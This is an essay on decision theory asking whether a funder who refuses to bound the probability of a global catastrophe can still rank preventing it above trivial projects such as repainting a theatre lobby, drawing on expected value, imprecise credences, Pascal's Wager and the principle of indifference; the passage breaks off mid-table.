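# Can Not Knowing the Probability of a Catastrophe Justify Putting It Before Trivial Projects?

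## What would a funder need to know to put a catastrophe first?

Some funders want to put preventing an enormous and unprecedented disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed most of humanity, ahead of ordinary projects. Some of them also decline to say even roughly how probable the disaster is, because they think nobody knows. An objection in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, holds that a funder who sets no bound at all on the risk cannot rank reducing it above even a trivial project. If so, the two positions conflict, although they seem compatible because people buy fire extinguishers without working out the odds of a fire.

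A funder needs some knowledge, but very little, to justify putting a catastrophe before trivial projects. Whether the objection is right depends on how much knowledge is needed.

### A grant, a theatre lobby and some bed nets

Suppose a funder has $1 million. She can spend it on reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, which is roughly everyone. The grant would remove one millionth of whatever risk exists, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 9.99999%. Or she can repaint the lobby of a theatre. People who walk through the lobby would enjoy the new paint a little, and their enjoyment would be worth, in total, say, one hundredth of a life saved.

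The usual way to compare such options is by expected value. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) defines this as the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

The catastrophe has some probability *p* of happening without the grant, over the period the grant affects. If the grant removes a fraction *r* of that risk and *L* lives are at stake, it reduces expected deaths from *pL* to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, saving *rpL* lives in expectation. Here *r* is 0.000001 and *L* is 8,000,000,000, so the grant saves 8,000*p* lives in expectation.

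Now let *t* stand for the value of the rival project. The grant has the higher expected value when *rpL* is greater than *t*, and the two are level when *p* equals

*p\** = *t* / (*rL*).

This is the break-even probability. Against the lobby it is 0.01 / 8,000, or 1.25 in a million. That is slightly more than the chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row.

The lobby is a deliberately weak alternative. Insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malarial mosquitoes while they sleep, are a serious one. At about $5,000 per life, $1 million of nets saves 200 lives, and the break-even probability rises to 200 / 8,000, or 2.5%. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) uses the same round numbers in an illustration, though its average for the net grants it directed from 2022 to 2024 is $5,500 per life. *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May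 2026)* (2026) describes GiveWell's largest grant to date, $276 million for net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. The break-even probability would be 2.3% at $5,500 per life and 3.0% at $4,100, so 2.5% is a fair round figure.

| Probability of catastrophe | Lives the grant saves in expectation | Better than the lobby (0.01)? | Better than the nets (200)? |
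|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000008 | No | No |
| 1.25 in a million | 0.01 | Level | No |
| 0.1% | 8 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 80 | Yes | No |
| 2.5% | 200 | Yes | Level |
| 17% | 1,360 | Yes | Yes |

The 17% in the last row is a real estimate. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the coming century: 10% for a disaster caused by AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. They arrive at a risk of at least 17% over a hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The choice of period matters a good deal here. A grant that shaves a millionth off the century's risk saves 1,360 lives in expectation and easily beats the nets, while one that shaves a millionth off a single decade's risk saves 148 and falls short. (Shulman and Thornley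 count any event that kills at least 5 billion people. With *L* at 5 billion the break-even probabilities become 4% against the nets and 2 in a million against the lobby, and the same comparisons come out the same way.)

### Why compare it with something so silly?

The two break-even probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000, and they pose quite different problems for a funder who is unsure about the risk. On these numbers, a funder who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1% should buy the nets. That funder can still regard the catastrophe as a grave threat, but thinks 200 children's lives are a lot to give up for a very small change in a modest probability.

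The funder can rank the grant above painting the lobby without knowing *p*. She needs only a lower bound, a figure that she is sure the probability does not fall below, and it can be extremely low. If she is sure that the risk is at least one in 100,000, the grant is worth at least eight times as much as the paint. Shulman and Thornley make the same point in defending their use of rough estimates: "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." Chappell's *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an essay on how people unsure about such risks should act, suggests that one could dismiss the danger if its probability were below "perhaps" one in a million, which is almost exactly the probability at which the grant and the paint would be worth the same.

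Philosophers who write about charity usually choose a more appealing alternative than painting a lobby. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which in 2013 gave a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The event cost the city about $105,000, which two donors covered. Many people would think that money well spent, and a reader who hesitates over the comparison may be responding to the boy. Few people feel strongly about a lobby, so if a way of reasoning doesn't let a funder rank the grant above the painting, some hidden merit in the painting is unlikely to be the reason.

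Only a lower bound on the probability can strengthen the case for the grant. An upper bound, a figure the funder is sure the probability does not exceed, can only strengthen the case for the rival. If she is sure that the risk is no more than 1%, that alone is enough to put the nets first. So a funder who says the probability is certainly under 10%, but won't say how far under, has no more basis for rejecting the lobby than one who gives no figure.

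A funder still needs a lower bound on the probability even if she counts a larger loss. The 8 billion in the example includes only people alive now, so if she also cares about the generations that a catastrophe would prevent, she will use a larger *L*. Making *L* a thousand times larger lowers the break-even probability against the lobby to 1.25 in a billion. That probability keeps falling as *L* grows, but it stays above zero for any finite loss.

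### Not knowing the risk, and not knowing what the grant does to it

The example stipulates that *r* is one part in a million, but real grants come with no such guarantee, and a funder may know much less about the grant's effect than about the danger. Suppose the grant removes only one part in a billion. Then it saves 8*p* lives, and the break-even probability against the lobby is 0.125%. No probability would make the grant match the nets, because even if the catastrophe were certain, the grant would save only eight lives.

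Worse, *r* may be negative, meaning that the grant increases the risk. Shulman and Thornley list accidental releases from biological laboratories among the reasons to fear a pandemic, and a grant for pandemic research might pay for such a laboratory. In that case, the more probable the catastrophe, the worse the grant. A funder can't work out whether her grant helps or hurts from a lower bound on *p*, or even from a precise value.

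The two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse because what matters in the end is the product of the two unknowns, *rp*, which is the amount by which the grant lowers the catastrophe's probability. A funder can't avoid setting a lower bound on that probability by setting one on *rp* instead. If she knows that the grant lowers the probability by at least one in a billion, then the probability must have been at least one in a billion to begin with. If she also accepts that the grant removes one part in a million of whatever risk exists, she must accept that the risk is at least one in a thousand.

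From here on the example holds *r* fixed, so that the only thing missing is *p*.

### Knight on risk and uncertainty

A figure for *p* might come from any of the three kinds of probability that the economist Frank Knight distinguished in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Writers on the subject still use his vocabulary. Some probabilities can be calculated from general principles, like the chance of a six on a fair die. Others come from counting, like the rate at which buildings of a certain type burn down. The rest are estimates, which people make when they have no valid basis for grouping the case with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision so particular that there are not enough similar ones to count.

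Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. A global catastrophe falls into the second category. Shulman and Thornley concede that no event of the size they discuss has ever occurred, so there is no long-run frequency to consult. They work instead from near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology.

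Knight thought that people facing uncertainty in his sense still have a probability to reason with. In his account, the manufacturer judges how probable an outcome is, then judges how far to trust that estimate. Knight also held that in a single isolated case, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they treat their estimate like any other probability. He added that a sensible person hardly ever regards a case as wholly isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. A catastrophe that kills nearly everyone seems to fall under that exception.

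Later writers often use the word in a stronger sense. For Mogensen, Knightian uncertainty is ignorance so deep that the evidence does not justify precise probabilities. Someone who appeals to "Knightian uncertainty" about a catastrophe might therefore mean only that the estimate rests on judgement rather than counting, in which case the funder still has a number she can use, or they might mean that she should not assign a precise probability.

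### What people mean by "I don't know the probability"

The sentence covers at least four positions, and they have very different consequences for the choice between the grant and the lobby.

Some people have a probability in mind but decline to state it. They may worry that it will sound more scientific than it is, or that someone will quote it back at them. GiveWell similarly withholds some precision when it rounds its cost per life up to the nearest $500, to avoid suggesting that its models can detect smaller differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a belief from both the act of eliciting it and the person's own access to it, so a funder might have a degree of belief that she can't identify by introspection. Her choices would still partly reveal it. If she reliably prefers the grant to the lobby and the nets to the grant, she is acting as though *p* lay between 1.25 in a million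 and 2.5%.

Others spread their confidence over several values. Chappell, for example, claims to be a "thoroughgoing" agnostic about the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century, meaning someone unsure whether to trust the historical record, the experts, or their own assessment of the arguments. Chappell's remedy is to give each approach some weight. Chappell thinks that anything from about 0.1% to 5% is reasonable, leans towards 1%, and admits that the numbers are more or less made up. A funder who is agnostic in this everyday sense still has a single probability, because she can average. If she gives a tenth of her confidence to a model on which the risk is 5%, and the rest to models on which there is no risk, her overall probability is 0.5%. The grant is then worth 40 lives, or four thousand lobbies. Averaging loses nothing that matters for this comparison, since the value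 of the grant is proportional to *p*.

Another funder has no weights to average with, but she will commit to a range of probabilities. Shulman and Thornley, who put the risk of nuclear war this century at around 3%, call it "reckless" to suppose that the risk is below 1%. If the funder accepts 1% as her lower bound and commits to nothing further, and if such a war would kill 8 billion people, she knows that the grant is worth at least 80 lives. That is enough to put it ahead of the lobby, but she can't yet say whether the nets are better.

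A few people set no bound on the probability at all. They think it might be zero, one in a trillion, one in a hundred, or close to one. This unbounded agnosticism is easy to confuse with the belief that the risk is negligible, but anyone who holds that belief has a definite opinion and should paint the lobby. The objection to ranking catastrophe first is aimed at the unbounded agnostic, and the other three funders can answer it in ways she cannot.

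Philosophers describe these positions in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. A precise credence is a single number. The funder who keeps her number to herself has a precise credence, and so does the funder who averages over several models.

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief given by a set of probabilities, often an interval such as 1% to 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion, and the person believes whatever the committee agrees on. It shows the idea's appeal with a case from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Imprecise credences are widely used, but Elga thinks a perfectly rational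 person would have an exact probability even here, and argues that people with imprecise credences can choose badly over a series of bets.

A vacuous credence, the formal version of unbounded agnosticism, is an imprecise credence that covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. The usual illustration compares two coins. You have watched one land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, and you know it is fair. You know only that the other may be biased, by any amount and in either direction. A person with precise credences will probably give heads a probability of one half for both coins, which hides the difference in evidence. On the imprecise view, the credence in heads is exactly one half for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin. Someone who truly suspends judgement about the unknown coin would refuse to bet on either side at any odds. Intervals this wide are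 controversial even among those who accept imprecise credences. Rinard (2013) argues against them in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*.

### Better, or merely permitted?

To put the catastrophe first, the funder must claim that the grant is better than the lobby, and that painting the lobby instead would be a mistake. She could also choose the grant while making only the weaker claim that it is permitted, meaning that choosing it isn't irrational.

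With a precise credence, the difference between being permitted and being required to fund the grant hardly matters, because one option has the higher expected value unless the two tie. With an imprecise credence, it can matter a great deal. Mogensen counts an act as permissible when the agent does not prefer any available alternative to it. An act can therefore be permissible because it is the best, because it ties for best, or because it and its rivals are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Decision rules determine how a set of probabilities becomes a ranking, but any rule that allows incomparable options will sometimes permit both the grant and the lobby. A funder in that position may give her million to the grant, but she has no complaint against a colleague who gives his to the painters.

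Incomparable options are different from equal ones, but the funder's choice won't show which she faces, because whatever she does with the money will look like a preference, or at least like indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a test that tells the two apart, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the matter. Suppose the same $1 million would repaint two lobbies instead of one, worth 0.02 of a life instead of 0.01. If the grant and the single lobby were exactly equal, the second lobby breaks the tie and she should hire the painters. If they were incomparable, the second lobby may change nothing, and she can remain undecided.

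## Why does refusing any bound on the risk block the ranking?

The objection to the unbounded agnostic, the funder who sets no bound on the risk at all, fits in four lines:

1. The grant has a higher expected value than the lobby only if the probability of catastrophe is above 1.25 in a million.
2. So a funder who ranks the grant above the lobby on expected value must accept that the probability is above 1.25 in a million.
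3. The unbounded agnostic doesn't accept this, because she doesn't accept any lower bound above zero.
4. So she can't rank the grant above the lobby on expected value without contradicting herself.

The first line is arithmetic, and comparing the grant with a more trivial project doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the painters only touch up a door frame, and the pleasure this gives people is worth a billionth of a life. The break-even probability drops to about one in eight trillion. That is still a lower bound, and the agnostic won't accept it either. She therefore can't rank the grant above any sure benefit, however small.

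She might resist the second line, since she can feel sure that the grant is better without thinking about 1.25 in a million. But once she accepts the other numbers in the example, ranking the grant higher is equivalent to accepting that lower bound. If she is more confident that preventing a nuclear war beats a coat of paint than that she has no idea of the probability, she should conclude that she had a lower bound all along. Many people who say they have no idea how probable a catastrophe is would probably conclude the same once they saw how low the figure was. The second line covers only rankings based on expected value. A more cautious decision rule, or a reason that involves no probability, might still support the same ranking.

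The third line doesn't mean she thinks the probability is low. So it doesn't follow that the lobby is better, and giving the money to the grant may still be permitted.

Some agnostics would say that they have no probability for the catastrophe at all, rather than a very wide range, but this doesn't help them justify the ranking. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss people who think that no probability, precise or imprecise, suits the question of whether God exists. Any expected value that depends on the missing probability is then undefined. As they write, "An inequality fails to hold when one side of it is undefined." Their remark is about a different comparison, but it applies here too, because without a value for *p*, 8,000*p* is neither greater nor smaller than 0.01.

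Several writers have come close to the four-line argument. In *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, Chappell goes further and argues that people who won't put even a rough number on something are in effect counting it as zero. The essay is aimed at donors who dismiss the suffering of shrimp because nobody can measure it precisely. This plausibly describes how people behave, since an unappealing cause without a number is easily left out of a budget. But it is too strong as an account of what the unbounded agnostic believes. If she counted the risk as zero, she would rank the lobby first, but she ranks neither project first.

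### The grant still beats burning the money

The agnostic can rank two options when one dominates the other, meaning that it is no worse in any case and better in some. For example, the grant dominates setting fire to the $1 million. If there was never any risk, neither saves anybody, but if there was any risk at all, the grant saves some lives in expectation and the fire saves none. She can therefore put the grant first without knowing anything about *p*.

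Dominance also lets her choose between grants. If a second grant costs the same and removes two millionths of the risk instead of one, it saves 16,000*p* lives, which is more than the first grant's 8,000*p* unless *p* is zero. So she could run a programme against nuclear war, picking the most effective project at every price, with no view about how probable a nuclear war is. But she couldn't justify funding the programme instead of the painters.

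Unlike the bonfire, the lobby is worth 0.01 of a life even if *p* is zero. The grant does worse than the lobby in that case, and a single such case is enough to defeat dominance, however small the lobby's benefit. Real budgets nearly always have some alternative use with a sure benefit, so a funder will rarely be comparing her grant with something as worthless as the bonfire.

### The wizard's terms

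The agnostic may reply that she can put the grant ahead of the paint without a figure for the probability, because she can't rule out that the catastrophe is quite probable. If it is, the grant is worth thousands of lives.

The trouble is that there are many other risks nobody can rule out. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), about a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. In a passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he imagines a wizard who says humanity will go extinct unless he gets $10 to cast a spell. If a bare possibility of saving everyone justifies the grant, it also justifies giving the wizard $10.

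The wizard also offers much better terms, since he promises to remove the whole risk for $10, while the grant removes a millionth of one for $1 million. With 8 billion lives at stake in both cases, a dollar given to the wizard does more expected good than a dollar spent on the grant unless the funder's catastrophe is at least 100 billion times as probable as the wizard's. Most people would say that it is, but that is a claim about probabilities, and "I can't rule it out" was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

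She can reply that if she sets no upper bound on the risk of nuclear war, but is sure that the wizard's story has less than one chance in a billion billion of being true, then the war might be probable and the wizard's threat can't be. This does distinguish her catastrophe from the invented ones, but it doesn't put the grant above the lobby. She sets no lower bound on the risk of war either, so she can't rule out that it has no chance of happening.

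Matthews calls the wizard's offer a case of Pascal's mugging, after a story that Hájek and Jackson retell from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, so he values the offer at 100 days and hands over the wallet. Hájek and Jackson add that he needn't wait for a mugger, since any stranger in a stadium might have the same powers. Pascal's problem differs from the agnostic's, because he assigns the offer a probability and acting on it loses him his wallet. Unlike Pascal, a funder who accepts a lower bound of one in 100,000 for nuclear war can put the grant above the lobby without taking seriously any chance as remote as one in 10 quadrillion.

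### Many gods and Christmas carols

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that everyone should wager on God. If God exists, those who wager on him gain an infinite reward, and everything else a person could gain or lose is finite. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so wagering on God has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that he exists.

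The best-known reply to Pascal's Wager is that there are many possible gods, so wagering on one may mean losing the reward another would have given. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes the people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. They add that the rival needn't be a god, since it could be a machine that produced supreme pleasure. According to the online notes *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Manson uses the same objection against a rule that would have us act on any possible catastrophe. A funder who relies on bare possibility also has to consider the catastrophe that happens only if she makes the grant. The two threats cancel out only if they are equally probable, and the agnostic hasn't said that they are.

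Thorstad (2025), in *The Nontrivial Probability Gambit*, calls this the naming game, because each side can keep naming new possibilities forever. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, which Thorstad would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The paper criticizes writers who give, say, a 1% chance to a very ambitious claim about the future without offering new evidence for it. One such claim is that the risk of extinction is high now, will soon fall steeply, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks the only way to end the game is to argue about which claims are more plausible.

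Chappell, one of the writers being criticized, answered that the carols are far less credible than the claim about risk, and that neither side may treat its own starting probabilities as the default. Another commenter, David Mathers, argued that the carols are less credible because they are a much more specific prediction, and because people can be expected to keep trying not to die, while hardly anyone will work towards the carols. Chappell and Thorstad disagree about who has the burden of proof, but both reject the carols because they are so improbable, and neither gives any weight to bare possibility.

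### An agnostic who includes zero

Alan Hájek brought imprecise credences into this debate in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager* (2000). His agnostic has a credence in God that ranges from zero up to some higher figure. Duncan (2003) sets out the reasoning in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* For every probability in the range except zero, belief has infinite expected value and is the better choice. At zero the infinite reward drops out, and the choice depends on whether a believer or a non-believer has the better life in a world without God. If the believer's life is at least as good, belief is at least as good at zero and better everywhere else, so dominance favours it. But if the believer's life is worse, non-belief is better at zero, while belief is still better at every other probability. Hájek concludes that rationality doesn't require this agnostic to believe.

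Pascal's wager raises the same problem as the funder's choice. Refusing to believe is like burning the money if belief is free, but like spending it on the lobby if belief would mean giving up a few pleasant Sundays. In the passage excerpted as *Vague credences*, Hájek suggests thinking of a vague opinion as many sharp ones, which could each belong to a different person. Pascal's argument was meant to persuade everyone except the strict atheist, but one of the agnostic's sharp opinions is the strict atheist's, which gives God's existence probability zero.

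Duncan thinks Hájek's agnostic should exclude zero from her range of probabilities for God's existence. On the usual account of learning from evidence, a probability of zero never rises, so she would keep zero in her range whatever she saw. Duncan is not a believer, but could be swayed by a booming voice from above followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, written across the sky. An agnostic who couldn't be swayed even by that is dogmatic. In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva also argues that including zero is irrational, and applies five decision rules to the Wager. If the range excludes zero, all five require betting on God. If it includes zero, only the most optimistic rule, which compares the best cases, is certain to require it.

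Ruling out a probability of zero, which repairs Pascal's argument, doesn't help the funder. Pascal's break-even probability is zero, because any positive probability of an infinite reward is enough, so zero is the only figure in the range that counts against him. The funder's break-even probability is 1.25 in a million. She can easily agree that the probability of a nuclear war isn't zero, as would most people who say they have no idea about the risk, but her range still includes one in ten million and one in a trillion, at which the lobby ranks higher.

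| What the agnostic accepts about the probability | Does an infinite reward beat a small sure benefit? | Does the grant, with 8 billion lives at stake, beat the lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| It may be zero | Not on every figure | Not on every figure |
| It is above zero, but may be as close to zero as you like | Yes | Not on every figure |
| It is at least one in 100,000 | Yes | Yes |

She can't fix this by making the finite stakes enormous either. Hájek and Jackson point out that a defender of the Wager could replace the infinite reward with a very large finite one. Only finitely many people will ever consider the argument, so among those who give God some positive probability, someone's is the lowest, and the reward need only be big enough to persuade that person. This requires each person to have a specific probability, whereas the unbounded agnostic leaves open a range of probabilities with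 no lowest one, so any finite reward is too small for some of them.

### Adding zeroes

Matthews's article also contains something close to the four-line argument. Alexander (2015) quotes an abridged version of the passage in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. It starts from Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each could lie ahead if people travel between solar systems and learn to emulate human brains in computers. Matthews wrote that giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, might lower the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by about 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save practically nobody. Both figures are values of the product *rp*, the amount by which the money lowers the probability. Matthews had no faith that anyone understands the risk well enough to say which is right. (Alexander counted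 the zeroes and got 10⁻⁶⁶, but Matthews's own result of 10⁻¹³ lives implies 10⁻⁶⁵.)

Alexander replied that the donation's chance of working probably isn't as low as 10⁻⁶⁶, because nothing is ever that unlikely. To show how small the number is, he describes a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado sucks the researcher into the air, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper then lands on his body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the 2016 presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander puts the chance per second of the tornado at 10⁻¹², the meteorite at 10⁻¹⁶ and the terrorists at 10⁻¹⁵. He multiplies these by 10⁻⁶ for the election and 10⁻¹⁶ for the two lottery wins to get 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives the donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working is therefore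 claiming that this story is ten times as likely as the donation working.

"Nothing ever is" goes a little too far, since a fair coin has about that chance of landing heads 219 times in a row. The reply is convincing about this particular number, but it doesn't justify the donation. Suppose Matthews agrees that the effect is at least 10⁻⁶⁵. The table below compares the $1,000 donation with the same amount spent on the lobby, at 0.00001 of a life, and on bed nets, at 0.2 of a life.

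| Donation lowers the chance of extinction by | Lives saved in expectation, out of 10⁵² | Better than the lobby? | Better than the nets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | No | No |
| 10⁻⁵⁷ | 0.00001 | Level | No |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.2 | Yes | Level |
| 10⁻⁴³ | 1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10³⁵ | Yes | Yes |

A lower bound of 10⁻⁶⁵ is a hundred million times too low to beat the paint, and two trillion times too low to beat the nets. Matthews exaggerated by choosing such a tiny figure, but the point would stand with 10⁻⁵⁸. Showing that 10⁻⁶⁵ is absurd does not establish the other figure, 10⁻¹⁷.

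Still, Alexander's method can work better than it does in his example. Without the election and the lottery, the question is whether the donation is more likely to work than somebody is to meet the tornado, the meteorite and the terrorists in one particular second. A person who says yes has accepted a lower bound of 10⁻⁴³, which is more than enough with 10⁵² lives at stake. She no longer fits the third line of the argument, because she has judged how probable something is, as the argument requires. Alexander also points out that astronomers can predict the yearly chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth fairly well, and that it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶. This is better evidence than any story, but it gives a lower bound only for the danger, and a funder would still need to know how much her money would reduce it.

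### Agnosticism doesn't favour the lobby either

To rank the lobby first on expected value, a funder must accept that the probability of catastrophe is below 1.25 in a million. The unbounded agnostic doesn't accept any upper bound either, so the same four-line argument also blocks this ranking, and her ignorance gives no reason to fund the lobby first.

People do reason in something like this way. The economist Tyler Cowen's blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), republished by The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. Cowen therefore recommends responding to predictions of disaster with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He considers extinction a distant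 possibility, like all the others, and says "we should take the plunge."

Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring to have no idea what was going to happen.

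Alexander then considers three ways to fill the gap in the argument. The first is that things that wipe out humanity are rare, so the probability should start low. But how rare they are depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, while by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. The second is that the future could go a hundred ways, and extinction is only one of them. But then anyone could lower the estimated risk from the alien starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts, or a home on Venus. The third is that a danger without proof has a probability of zero, which Alexander compares to the early assurances that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people.

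Cowen does put an upper bound on the risk, though, if a vague one, by calling it "pretty unlikely." Alexander asks whether "distant possibility" means 33% (his own estimate), 5 to 10%, or 1%, and the difference matters to the funder. If the catastrophe the grant addresses had any of those probabilities, the grant would rank above the lobby, but at 1% it would rank below the nets.

Cowen's case for the plunge also rests on more than ignorance. He thinks that the period of calm most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, that AI may help with other dangers, and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. These may be good reasons, but the last is a forecast, which is hard to square with the claim that no one can foresee those futures. Cowen also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it, so he seems to think the risk is worth spending some money on despite his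 agnosticism.

If, as Alexander replies, "we have no idea, so it will be fine" is a bad argument, then so is "we have no idea, so this must come first." He thinks no one has to choose between them, because a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%.

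## Does not knowing already commit the funder to a probability?

If Alexander is right that a totally uncertain person should say 50%, then nobody is an unbounded agnostic, and the four-line argument applies to no one. On his view, a funder who says she has no idea whether a nuclear war will kill everyone is committed to a probability of 50%, even if she doesn't realize it. At that probability, the grant saves 4,000 lives in expectation, which makes it worth 400,000 lobbies and twenty times as much as the nets.

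The comparison with the nets ought to make the funder uneasy. She knows nothing about the probability of nuclear war, yet she would find the choice between the grant and the nets easy, while someone who had studied the subject and settled on 3% would find it fairly close, at 240 lives against 200.

### Three coins

Alexander defends the 50% in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), an essay about giving probabilities to events that happen only once. He asks for the chance of heads in three cases. In one, the coin is fair. In another, you suspect the coin is biased but don't know towards which side. In the last, it may be something other than a coin, such as a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, and Alexander has sorted its outcomes into two bins and called one "heads" without telling you which.

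The answer is 50% every time, although you know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery object. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. The word "no" works the same way. It is a perfectly good answer to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, even though dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and the second rests on nobody ever having suggested such a link.

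This is a good reply to people who think that giving a number means claiming expertise, but it doesn't show that the funder should say 50%. The mystery object gets 50% because Alexander assigned the labels arbitrarily and kept them secret, so the more likely bin is equally likely to be heads or tails. That reasoning doesn't apply to "a nuclear war kills everyone" and "it doesn't," because nobody assigned those labels arbitrarily.

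Alexander says that a person with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%, but he doesn't think any real person should. People balk at 50%, he says, because they know quite a lot. They know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, that it has lasted for eons, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. They weigh all this and reach an estimate, and in his view stating it as a number is no more presumptuous than saying "seems unlikely." This is more useful to the funder than the 50%, because it gives her a reason to look at what she knows.

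### Twenty coins in the lobby

The rule behind the 50% is the principle of indifference. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, says roughly that if we have no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes over the others, we should believe each of them equally. This works well for dice, where everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Norton repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle, in which the outcomes can be listed in two ways. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and you have no idea which, so the probability of France is one third. But he also comes from either France or the British Isles, and you have no idea which, so the probability of France is one half.

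The funder can do the same with the end of the world. If she treats catastrophe and no catastrophe this century as equally likely, catastrophe gets 50%. If she instead gives equal probability to a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an AI disaster and none of these, catastrophe gets 75%. Now suppose that any survivors will toss twenty coins in the theatre lobby at the end of the century. The coins can land in 1,048,576 ways, and a catastrophe that leaves nobody to toss them is one more possibility. If she treats all of these possibilities as equally likely, catastrophe gets slightly less than one in a million. That is below the break-even probability, so she should hire the painters.

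*Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) raises the same problem for choices. Suppose one option yields 8 in one state of the world and 2 in another, while a second option yields 1 and 7. With equal probabilities the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option is better. Splitting the second state into two duplicates changes only how the states are listed, but if all three states then get a probability of one third, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option is better.

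If a funder gives 50% to every statement she knows nothing about, she must give it to invented ones too, including the claim that the wizard will save humanity for $10. His spell then saves 4 billion lives in expectation. She also can't apply the rule consistently to real threats. If she gives 50% to each of war, pandemic and AI disaster, and 50% to "at least one of the three", she is committed to thinking that if any of the three happens, all of them will.

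We know that "catastrophe or no catastrophe" is a more sensible list than one with a million coin tosses in it because we know that the coins have nothing to do with the war. A defender of the principle who prefers the first list for being more sensible is relying on that knowledge. Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of a list would entitle us to be indifferent among the outcomes on that list alone, and adds that even if there were a reason to favour one list, a sufficiently ignorant person wouldn't know it.

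Norton thinks the principle is nearly a platitude, and that the paradoxes come from assuming that ignorance must take the form of a probability. Someone completely ignorant about the traveller should have the same degree of belief in "France", in "Ireland" and in "France or Ireland". Since the first two exclude each other, the probability of "France or Ireland" is the sum of their probabilities, so all three can be equal only if they are zero. But the probabilities across the whole list must add up to one, so they can't all be zero. The unbounded agnostic describes her own ignorance in a similar way.

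### Several models, some of them gloomy

Chappell suggests spreading confidence over several approaches, which is a better version of the reply because it starts from the various things a puzzled person might believe. The approaches include the historical record, expert opinion, one's own reading of the arguments, and the Fermi paradox. The paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and one possible explanation is that something usually destroys intelligent species before they can spread through space. On Chappell's range of 0.1% to 5%, the grant is worth between 8 and 400 lives.

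Here is how that might go for the funder, with invented numbers.

| Approach | Her confidence in it | Risk if it is right | Adds to her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's record | 60% | 0.01% | 0.006% |
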